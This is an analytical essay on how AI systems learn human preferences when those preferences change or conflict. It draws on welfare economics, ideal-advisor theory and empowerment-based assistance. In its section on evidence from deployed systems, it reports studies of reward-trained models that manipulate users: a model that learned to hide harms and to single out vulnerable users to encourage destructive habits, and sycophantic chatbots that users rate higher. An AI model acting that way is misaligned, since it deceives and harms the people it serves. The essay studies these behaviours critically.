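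They also prove that, under the real-time standard, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change a person's preferences if the person could then collect more reward on average than the AI could ever provide without the change. The proof covers a simple class of cases in which preferences can change once and never change back. Shorter planning avoids this but encourages clickbait, because a short-sighted AI ignores the trust it loses later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

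In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged. Once she is energised, she is glad of it and thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has exactly the same situations, actions and scores as that of Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would favour Bob's preferences from before the change and Diana's from after it, but no rule based only on the scores can do both.

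Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect every relevant detail. The most obvious such detail is how the change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind a change in someone's moral judgements. A system should give later judgements more weight if they reflect more thought, but use a training method that tolerates noise if the person's answers merely fluctuate. Both patterns can look like inconsistency in the data, so a record of choices may not settle this question either.

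Several of the eight standards compare what the AI does with what would have happened without it. This comparison supplies the default that Armstrong and Mindermann's definition lacks, so leaving the woman alone no longer counts as interference. But inaction is hard to define for a system in constant use. Her home system runs the lights, so "doing nothing" could mean leaving them on, leaving them off, or setting them as she would have in a house without the system. Carroll and colleagues recognise this difficulty and recommend more caution where inaction is hardest to define.

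Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a standard requiring every possible self to agree would probably recommend inaction most of the time. They think AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and propose limits on this influence. The AI would try to improve a person's well-being while keeping the conflict between their short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values below a cap. It would also cap how dissatisfied the person is when they look back at the end.

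These two caps would permit some of the changes they are meant to prevent. If the woman is giving in to temptation, her wish for another episode conflicts with her concern for tomorrow. An AI could end the conflict by making her stop caring about tomorrow, and afterwards she might have no complaints. Kanwal and Tran also require that the AI not manipulate people, and preventing such a change would depend mostly on that requirement. They offer their model as a sketch, and an AI that followed it would still need some way to recognise manipulation.

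### Evidence from systems in use

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise clicks are closest to the real-time standard, and RLHF is closest to the final standard, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Like a recommender system, a model trained with RLHF can gain by influencing the people who judge its responses.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the harms, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers describe this setting as unrealistic because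 it assumes every user responds this way.

They dropped that assumption in a therapy-like setting, where as few as 2% of users approved when the model encouraged their destructive habits. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find vulnerable people if they exist, but not how common they are.

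*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic, meaning that it readily took the user's side, or not. On a seven-point scale, participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those with the other chatbot, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

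The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so the study shows that users would reward sycophancy, but not that training on user feedback produces it. It is less clear whether the participants' preferences changed. Someone who becomes surer of being in the right has changed a belief, and may want the friendship as much as before. The study also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not their later behavior.

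Some evidence suggests that social media changes attitudes more broadly. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study compared having Facebook with not having it, so the effects could come from parts of the service other than its automated ranking of posts.

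In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. The study was observational and mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what happened next.

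Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If we judge these conversations by the users' later preferences, they were failures, even if the users approved of them at the time. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. By that standard, the same kind of influence is a success for as long as they believe the theories.

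## Whether there is a rational self to recover

A person's preferences can conflict before and after a change, or between noon and eleven at night. An AI serving such a person might look for more stable underlying preferences, the ones they would act on if they never made a mistake. Economists tried this first. They usually judge how good a policy is for people by how well it satisfies the preferences they infer from people's choices, which works only if those choices are consistent.

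### Choices that disagree

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe experiments in which people's preferences between the same options depended on how the choice was presented. In one, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, so both groups had the same options. The median value of the mug was $3.12 among the students who were choosing and $7.12 among those who were selling.

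In another study, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to choose something unhealthy than those who picked after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

Psychologists can explain both results. Losing something feels worse than failing to gain it, and a hungry person can easily imagine being hungry next week. It also seems irrational for people to value a mug twice as much because somebody has handed it to them. But an economist can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

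Some mistakes are easier to identify. Energy companies may sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues are willing to call this an error, because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing and the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them. An apple and a Mars bar can't be ranked without knowing what the customer prefers.

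### Purified preferences

*Purified preferences* are the preferences a person would supposedly have without their reasoning errors. Thaler and Sunstein, the best-known advocates of using psychology to steer people towards better choices, say that people choose badly when they lack attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. On their account, people's welfare depends on what they would choose if they had all four in full.

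Bernheim and Rangel suggest a cautious way to find these preferences. They discard choices that a person made while unable to process information properly, and rank two options only if the person consistently picked the same one in the remaining choices between them. This can leave many pairs unranked.

In a more ambitious proposal, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey to go on. The doctor fits a model that allows for two biases, an exaggerated fear of losses and a distorted sense of probability, then removes both from the model and picks the treatment it ranks highest. A value learner with a built-in model of human bias does much the same when it infers a reward function and ignores the rest of the planner.

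Purification can give a complete standard only if the corrected preferences are the same in every setting. If someone's corrected preference for cake still depended on where the cake stood, an economist still couldn't use it to decide where to put the cake. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein rely on this assumption without defending it.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an *inner rational agent* trapped in a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent always knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent would have done with a better shell.

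Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied to the philosopher Daniel Hausman in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). They use "inner agent" to mean only an assumed ability to form consistent judgements whenever no error gets in the way, and they acknowledge that no economist believes in a second person inside the head.

They object that psychology does not support this assumption. Suppose shoppers give more weight to the product features they notice, and a shop's display affects which features they notice. This is enough to explain why displays change what people buy. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation.

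Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists often call System 2, could produce a full set of preferences by itself. System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1, and much of its work seems to be helping System 1 with difficult problems. These points count against identifying System 2 with the inner agent and System 1 with the shell.

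This objection is not decisive, because a standard of correctness doesn't have to explain behaviour. A psychologist could fully explain why a child wrote 7 + 5 = 11 without mentioning that the sum is 12, and the child would still be wrong. But arithmetic has a correct answer, and it is less clear that correct reasoning would always determine what people should prefer.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

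Joe eats in a cafeteria that offers cake and fruit. He takes whichever is more prominent on the counter and would pay a little extra for it. The director wants to arrange the counter so that Joe gets what he really prefers.

Infante and colleagues imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published. His choices would reveal Joe's purified preferences, as Thaler and Sunstein define them. Infante and colleagues ask whether he would ignore the layout of the counter.

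SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He can do any calculation needed to choose between them, but he first needs a rule for weighing health against pleasure, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a uniquely correct rule exists. If his reasons favour neither option, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and acting on it breaks no principle of reasoning. A perfect reasoner might therefore choose cake one day and fruit the next only because their positions had changed.

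One reply is that a truly rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner could do this by inventing a ranking, perhaps by tossing a coin, and sticking to it. But nobody could discover that ranking by studying Joe, because Joe never had it.

Another common argument is that people without consistent preferences can be exploited, since a trader could lead them through a series of swaps that leaves them poorer. Infante and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who refuses every swap, whatever they own. This person can't lose anything through swaps, yet no fixed ranking of the options would explain all their refusals.

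Joe's choices would also mislead a value learner. Suppose he takes the front item 90% of the time and the cafeteria puts the cake at the front on 80% of days, so he eats cake on 74% of days. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that doesn't account for the layout will infer that cake is worth about 1 unit more to him than fruit. If the fruit were at the front on 80% of days, it would infer that fruit is worth about 1 unit more. An AI that also arranged the counter could therefore produce the preference it infers and tries to satisfy.

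A better learner could treat the layout's effect on Joe's choices as a bias and infer that cake and fruit are worth the same to him. But it would then count the extra money he pays for the front item as a mistake. A reward function has to score both options, so it can't represent someone who has no settled view of which is better.

The example depends on the assumption that Joe's reasons don't settle his choice. Some people have a firm view about cake, and SuperReasoner would presumably share it if he started from their tastes. Infante and colleagues show that perfect reasoning need not produce consistent preferences, but not how often it would fail to.

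### The Allais paradox

With gambles there is at least a well-developed theory of what consistency requires. *Expected utility theory* gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding up the results. The economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles that cause trouble for it. Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for the theory, discussed this version in 1954:

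| Situation | Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. These preferences are inconsistent with the theory. We can show this by setting the utility of nothing at 0, of $500,000 at 1 and of $2,500,000 at v.

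- Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v must be below 1.1.
- Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

No value of v satisfies both. A person can become consistent by changing either choice:

| Repair | Choice that changes | Implied value of v | Effect of the change on average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 1 and 3 | The second | Below 1.1 | $195,000 less |
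| Gambles 2 and 4 | The first | Above 1.1 | $195,000 more |

Both repairs are consistent with expected utility theory. Average winnings don't show which one is right either, because the theory allows people to dislike risk and give up money to avoid it.

Savage made the common pair of choices himself and was troubled to find that they broke his own axioms. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

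| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

In both situations, the last 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he ignored them and asked himself only whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

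Infante and colleagues do not object to how Savage made up his mind. But they point out that he introduced a third choice and let it overrule one of the first two. Nothing shows that this reasoning leads to the only correct way to make his choices consistent, or that someone who had never reasoned this way already preferred Gamble 3.

An AI could easily have corrected Savage in the other direction. Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Under this assumption, v is about 1.64 for someone who starts with $50,000. An AI that assumed this would have accepted Savage's choice of Gamble 4 and talked him out of Gamble 1.

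Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker's method does give an answer. In their model, people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The common choices then fit whenever

w(1) − w(0.99) > w(0.10) × (v − 1) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

On a typical curve from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the step from 99% to certainty counts for about 8.8 percentage points, and the step from 10% to 11% for about 0.9. Someone with those weights makes the common choices if v is between about 1.05 and 1.47. The method then replaces the weights with the true probabilities, so it recommends Gambles 1 and 3 if v is below 1.1 and Gambles 2 and 4 if v is above 1.1.

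This recommendation depends on treating the curved weights as an error. Infante and colleagues ask what the error could be, since the experimenter tells people all the probabilities. Somebody who has been told that an outcome has a 1% chance doesn't believe the chance is 8.8%. They behave *as if* they believed this and calculated expected utilities, but few people make such calculations.

Perhaps neither choice is a mistake. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune may feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. If so, the two outcomes differ, and the proof that the choices are inconsistent fails because it assigns both outcomes the same utility. The economist Michael Bacharach argued more generally that decision theory doesn't determine which things count as the same. But this defense can't excuse every choice, because someone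 who draws fine enough distinctions between outcomes can make any set of choices look consistent.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the doctor's method, which they call *regularisation*. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to assign one home address to a person who has two. This is a convenient way to make the data fit the model, but nobody would claim that it shows where the person really lives. A doctor could likewise tidy up a patient's answers to reach a decision, without claiming that the tidy version already existed in the patient's mind.

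### Regret as evidence

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three criticisms of purified preferences. The methodological criticism is that such preferences have no basis in psychology. The epistemological one is that there is little evidence about what they are. The normative one is that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences.

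He rejects the methodological criticism because he thinks an observer can identify a mistake without assuming that people have an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and Joe can confirm or dispute it.

Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but also about small pleasures and about not being ruled by his resolutions. He decides that this is a moment for spontaneity when he sees the cake in the cafeteria, then regrets eating it when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he had left home without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. His regret depends on the setting as much as his choices do. Asking Joe which setting shows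 his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting in which he is asked.

The woman who stays up late has the same difficulty. On the temptation reading, she gives too little weight in the evening to tomorrow's tiredness, but by morning she may give too little to last night's fun. Suppose that in the morning she counts the 2 units of fun at a third and the 3 units of tiredness in full. The late night then feels worth about −2.3 instead of −1. If the tiredness were only 1.5 units, the late night would be worth 0.5 with equal weights, but she would still regret it in the morning. An AI that trusted her regret would then stop her from staying up, even though the late night was good for her with equal weights.

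This reply doesn't refute Hausman's original example, because Joe regrets only the cake in that version. If someone regretted an act whenever they looked back on it, and never regretted holding back, we would have a good reason to call the act a mistake. Infante and colleagues have shown that a single regret isn't enough to call it one.

To address the epistemological criticism, Hausman suggests eliciting people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that such experiments are possible. People asked to choose between two options may pick one but put a higher price on the other when asked what each is worth, and neither question is obviously biased. In any case, Infante and colleagues say their main claim is about whether preferences of the required kind exist, and they see no general reason to think so.

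Hausman has a stronger answer to the normative criticism. In his view, preferences are evidence about what is good for people, but satisfying them is not the same as being well off. He is also wary of nudges, because they can influence someone without persuading them. An economist could therefore conclude that Joe would be better off with fruit and still leave the counter alone. A value learner doesn't have this option unless its designers add it.

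### Consistency without an inner agent

A defender of purification could also define purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, but who otherwise differs from the real person as little as possible. This definition doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so it requires no hidden mechanism. Similarly, a friend can point out that someone's plans conflict without claiming to have found a perfect planner inside them.

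Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this means choosing the fruit, but intends to take the cake. Dropping his intention to take the cake might be the smallest change that makes him consistent, but dropping his intention to stay healthy would make him just as consistent. For the Allais choices, the two possible changes are equally small, because each reverses one preference and leaves the other alone.

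Something else has to break the tie. For Joe, it might be the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. Hausman holds that purified preferences are only evidence about a person's welfare, and if he is right, it is reasonable to count other evidence too. But the observer is then relying on a general view about what is good for people, and Joe's own attitudes no longer decide the matter. For the Allais gambles, it is hard to think of comparable common knowledge.

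The preferences of an imaginary, consistent version of a person may also be a poor guide for the real one. A consistent Joe might enjoy a week of nothing but fruit, but the real Joe might sell the fruit and buy a chocolate bar.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues more broadly that a person's welfare depends on their informed preferences, and answers several objections, including the one about the inner rational agent. That objection can't be the whole case against purification, because the definition in terms of consistency doesn't assume an inner agent. But that definition often leaves more than one candidate for the person's real preferences.

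### When an inconsistency is a mistake

Economists may not need a general answer. Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences sometimes depend on the setting, but doesn't think economists should stop using them as a standard. He argues that they should find out why a particular choice varies, because the reason determines whether they may correct it.

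A customer who chooses the wrong energy tariff because the price list is confusing would be a good candidate for correction, but Joe would not be if he takes whatever is at the front because his reasons favour neither option. Their behaviour may look equally inconsistent, so an AI would need evidence about how each decided.

An AI would also have to make some assumption when it couldn't find the source of an inconsistency. A blog post from the LSE argues that many basic desires, such as those for health or tasty food, are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. On this view, each of a person's inconsistent choices is presumed acceptable unless there are specific grounds for suspecting a mistake, such as a false belief. Purification presumes the opposite, treating inconsistency itself as a sign of error. An AI that followed the post's approach would correct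 people less often and would miss some real mistakes.

A person's plans might sometimes provide the missing evidence. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) proposes a kind of preference based on a person's values, and discusses people who choose according to their plans. If Joe had committed himself to eating well, an observer would have some reason to favour the fruit wherever the cafeteria put it. The paper doesn't claim that such preferences cover every choice. Preferences of this kind wouldn't help with the Joe who also values spontaneity, because he has to decide each time whether to keep to the plan.

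### The impossibility result

The disagreement so far is about which features of a situation should count. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* reduces this disagreement to four axioms and presents an impossibility result. In the article, a *context* is a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but that the economist considers irrelevant to their welfare, such as the layout of a counter.

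| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | What is better for a person must depend on their own choices |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person makes the same choices in every context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever the person chooses in a context is better for them in that context |

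More exactly, normative individualism is the view that x is better for someone than y if they would choose x over y in every context, and that x can be better for them only if they would choose it over y in at least one context.

Traditional economics assumed that context doesn't affect what people choose. Under that assumption, all four axioms are compatible. If Joe would choose cake wherever it was placed, individualism implies that cake is better for him in every context, as the last two axioms also require.

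If Joe takes whatever is at the front, behavioural context-independence is false. By consumer sovereignty, cake is better for him when it is at the front, and fruit is better when the cafeteria swaps them. But under normative context-independence, either the same option is better for him in both arrangements or neither is better. The economist therefore has to give up either consumer sovereignty or normative context-independence. Individualism doesn't resolve the conflict, because Joe chooses each option in one arrangement and neither in both.

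Purification keeps normative context-independence and gives up consumer sovereignty. The article argues that this choice is hard to justify when behaviour depends on context, and concludes that there might be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. That conclusion is rightly tentative, because the two axioms logically conflict but the conflict doesn't show which one is false. A defender of purification can still insist that the position of a cake has nothing to do with what is good for Joe.

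Joe's choices in different contexts could perhaps vote. Suppose he ranks three desserts differently in three situations:

| Situation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Cake | Fruit | Yoghurt |
| In front of the mirror | Fruit | Yoghurt | Cake |
| In a hurry | Yoghurt | Cake | Fruit |

Cake beats fruit in two situations out of three, fruit beats yoghurt in two, and yoghurt beats cake in two. The majority preference is therefore circular and gives Joe no best dessert, although each of his rankings is consistent. Economists have long known that majority voting among different people can produce such cycles. An AI that tried to combine someone's rankings from different moods into a single ranking would need some other rule, and the choice of rule could decide what that person "really" wanted.

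*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, a 2023 working paper by Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, presents the axioms as values that economists hold. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should therefore say openly which ones they accept. They regard normative individualism as arguably the most important to keep, and warn that an economist who decides in advance what welfare consists of may violate it.

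They also propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that leaves room for error. A choice has authority only if the person knows about the irrelevant features that influence it. If Joe doesn't realise that the layout affects him, his choice of cake doesn't establish that cake is better for him, and the remedy is to tell him. Knowing may not be enough, since an addict can be fully aware of a craving and still wish to be free of it. But the proposal gives an AI something to do that doesn't require a theory of Joe's true preferences. (The economist Robert Sugden goes further and would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, whatever they choose.)

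### What a fully informed self would want

Philosophers have a similar idea that doesn't depend on economists' axioms. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want them to want. Such theories are called *ideal-advisor theories*.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would be hard for him to digest. A version of Lonnie who understood his condition would want him to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are better for him.

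The advisor chooses for the real person rather than for itself. A Lonnie who knew everything wouldn't need a guidebook, but he might want the real Lonnie to have one. This approach improves on the simplest form of purification, which gives a flawed person whatever a flawless person would choose for himself.

David Sobel objected in the 1990s that no single advisor could have all the necessary information. To compare two lives fairly, the advisor would have to know what each is like to live, and gaining some of this knowledge can rule out gaining the rest. Someone who has lived in a large modern city can't experience a secluded religious community as a person who has never known anything else would. The advisor could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next. But it would eventually have to remember all of them at once, and its verdict might then be unstable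 or depend on how the memories came back.

The advisor might also give terrible advice. A person who would rather die than live with severe brain damage might, after knowing everything, feel the same way about becoming ordinary again. But that wouldn't mean ordinary people would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati also questioned the advisor's authority. What someone can appreciate depends on their character. A shy person and a thrill-seeker could know the same facts about a crowded party but understand its appeal differently. To appreciate every possible life, the advisor would need traits that no one person could have together, or would have to change so much that it was no longer recognisably the person it was advising. Its wishes might then have no more authority over that person than a well-informed stranger's.

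These objections are most serious for the largest questions, such as which kind of life would be best for someone. Lonnie needs only one fact, and learning it wouldn't change who he is. Full information might also help the woman who stays up late, if she was wrong about how tired she would be. But if she already knows and is still unsure whether the fun is worth the tiredness, her advisor has to weigh them too. An advisor with her present character might not reach an answer, and she could reasonably ask why the answer of an advisor with a different character should count as hers.

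## What respecting a person's actual choices requires

If no ideal version of the woman can speak for her, her home system could go by what she actually chooses, which can mean following any of at least five different rules.

| Rule | What the home system does | What this assumes about her good |
|---|---|---|
| Treat whatever she does as what she wants | Counts her 73 late nights and her 27 early ones as equally correct | Her choices are never mistakes |
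| Imitate her | Plays another episode on 73 evenings in 100 when it decides for her | Her habits are good enough to continue |
| Leave her way of deciding alone and help with the rest | Makes the morning after a late night easier | Deciding in her own way matters, and the AI can tell what else would help |
| Widen her options without ranking them | Makes sure she can have either kind of evening | Having the choice is good for her, whatever she does with it |
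| Follow the norms of a good assistant | Does as she asks, and tells her what she would want to know | People can agree on how to help her without agreeing on what is best for her |

### Counting her choices as correct, or copying them

Economists call the preferences they read directly from people's choices *revealed preferences*. An AI that took this idea literally would be using the greedy planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Every choice is correct under that planner, so the AI would have no reason to correct the woman.

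The AI would have no reason to leave her alone either. Suppose it showed her trailers so tempting that she stayed up on all 100 evenings. She would still be doing what she does, so 100 late nights would score as well as 73. This rule blocks the argument for correcting people, but it also removes any standard by which manipulating them would be wrong.

Imitation at least has a fixed target, which is her present habits. Suppose the system decides for her each evening, playing another episode on a random 73% of evenings. Over a year, it would play another episode about as often as she does. But it would match her choice on a given evening only 61% of the time, because 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.61. If it played another episode every night, it would match her 73% of the time. An AI can therefore copy how often someone does things and still get many of the individual choices wrong. It could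 improve by learning what distinguishes the evenings when she stops early, but even if it predicted every choice correctly, it would repeat her mistakes.

### Helping without changing how she decides

The system could instead leave her planner alone and improve the situations she faces. On the temptation reading, a late night gives her 2 units of fun and 3 units of harm from tiredness, which she counts at a third. Suppose the system makes breakfast and warms up the car, reducing the harm to 1.5. A late night now feels worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and she stays up on about 82 evenings in 100. But each late night is now actually worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so her total rises from −73 to about 41. Her policy hasn't changed, because it covers every situation, including this new one in which her usual way of deciding works better.

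This rule limits the AI's methods but doesn't set its goal. The system could also turn off the heating at eleven. If the cold lowered the immediate value of a late night from 2 to −2, she would stay up on only 5 evenings and lose 24 units instead of 73. This wouldn't change how she decides, but few people would call it respectful. It would also help only if the temptation reading is right, while an easier morning would help on the slip reading too. Designers could restrict the AI to help that works on every plausible reading, but they would still have to decide which readings are plausible.

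### More options, without a ranking

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, proposes a standard that doesn't depend on what people would choose. According to his *opportunity criterion*, a set of options gives a person at least as much opportunity as another if it contains everything in the other, and more opportunity is better for the person even if their choices change from day to day. Joe, who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the cafeteria, is better off with cake and fruit on sale than with fruit alone, and we can say so without knowing which he really prefers. Sugden treats people as responsible for all their choices, even conflicting ones.

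By this criterion, the home system should let the woman have either kind of evening, and full correction in either direction is bad for her because it takes away one of those options.

The criterion can't rank two sets of options when neither contains the other. For example, it can't say whether the system should let her choose between television and an early night or between an audiobook and an early night. Counting the options doesn't help much, because 500 nearly identical programmes don't give her 500 times as much choice as one. An AI that has to choose between many possible actions needs a measure that can compare such sets.

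### Rewarding control over outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced such a measure in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens afterwards:

Empowerment = max I(action; later situation)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits an observer learns about the later situation by finding out what the person did. The maximum covers every way the person might choose among their actions. *Effective empowerment* drops the maximum and uses the person's present policy. For the woman's evenings, the two measures give these values:

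| What the home system does | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks | 1 bit | 0.84 bits |
| Always plays another episode | 0 | 0 |
| Always shuts everything down | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of what she asks | 1 bit | 0.84 bits |

Empowerment gives complete correction the lowest possible score, because nothing she asks for would make any difference.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in both measures. They record how much her orders determine the outcome, but not whether she gets what she asked for. She could learn to ask for the opposite of what she wants, but until she did, the system would get a perfect score while giving her the wrong thing every evening.

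Effective empowerment would rise from 0.84 bits to 1 if she stayed up on exactly half her evenings, because her orders would then be hardest to predict. An AI that tried to increase effective empowerment and could influence her habits would therefore have a reason to push her towards an even split, although nothing suggests that she wants one.

### Experiments with empowerment

In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues made empowerment part of an assistant's reward:

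R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight given to the person's empowerment. The assistant doesn't have to infer what the person is trying to do.

Four years later, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a way to estimate effective empowerment in more complicated settings. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. An AI assisted a simulated cook they had trained to copy human play.

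| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | *AvE* method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the coordination ring kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the cook's lead even though a second pot was nearly full. The empowerment method scored highest in all three kitchens. However, the method that inferred the cook's reward did clearly worse than random actions in the cramped room, so the comparison is weak evidence of how empowerment would fare against a good inference method.

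Myers, Ellis and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward J that a Boltzmann-rational person collects:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

High empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if the AI looks far enough ahead, the person can eventually reach every situation, and the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the situations they might want. But this is an average over everything the person might want, so it guarantees nothing for someone who wants one thing in particular. The researchers give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised the family's options might try to stop them.

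Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They reasoned that writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method takes a stretch of existing code, finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write only that continuation, so in effect it imitates programmers only where they are easy to predict.

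In tests where a second language model played the programmer, the assistant raised the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant that only imitated the next stretch of code. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to an ordinary model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary model's. But the new assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so participants may just have liked being interrupted less.

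The threshold for "likely enough" determines which decisions the person gets to make. It was 80% in the simulations and about 6% in the study with people. With the 80% threshold, the home system would wait for the woman's instructions, since she stays up on only 73% of evenings, but with the 6% threshold it could start the next episode by itself. If she stays up because she gives in to temptation, automating her most predictable choice would entrench a habit that harms her.

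### Other people, and other goals

If the woman lives with a partner, a home system that gives her full control of the living-room lights may reduce his control of his own evening. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

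The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Any loss counts, however small, so these percentages measure how common the effect was in the simulation, not how severe. Making the assistant more capable didn't always make the problem worse, and with the same layouts, the rate depended heavily on the assistant's goal.

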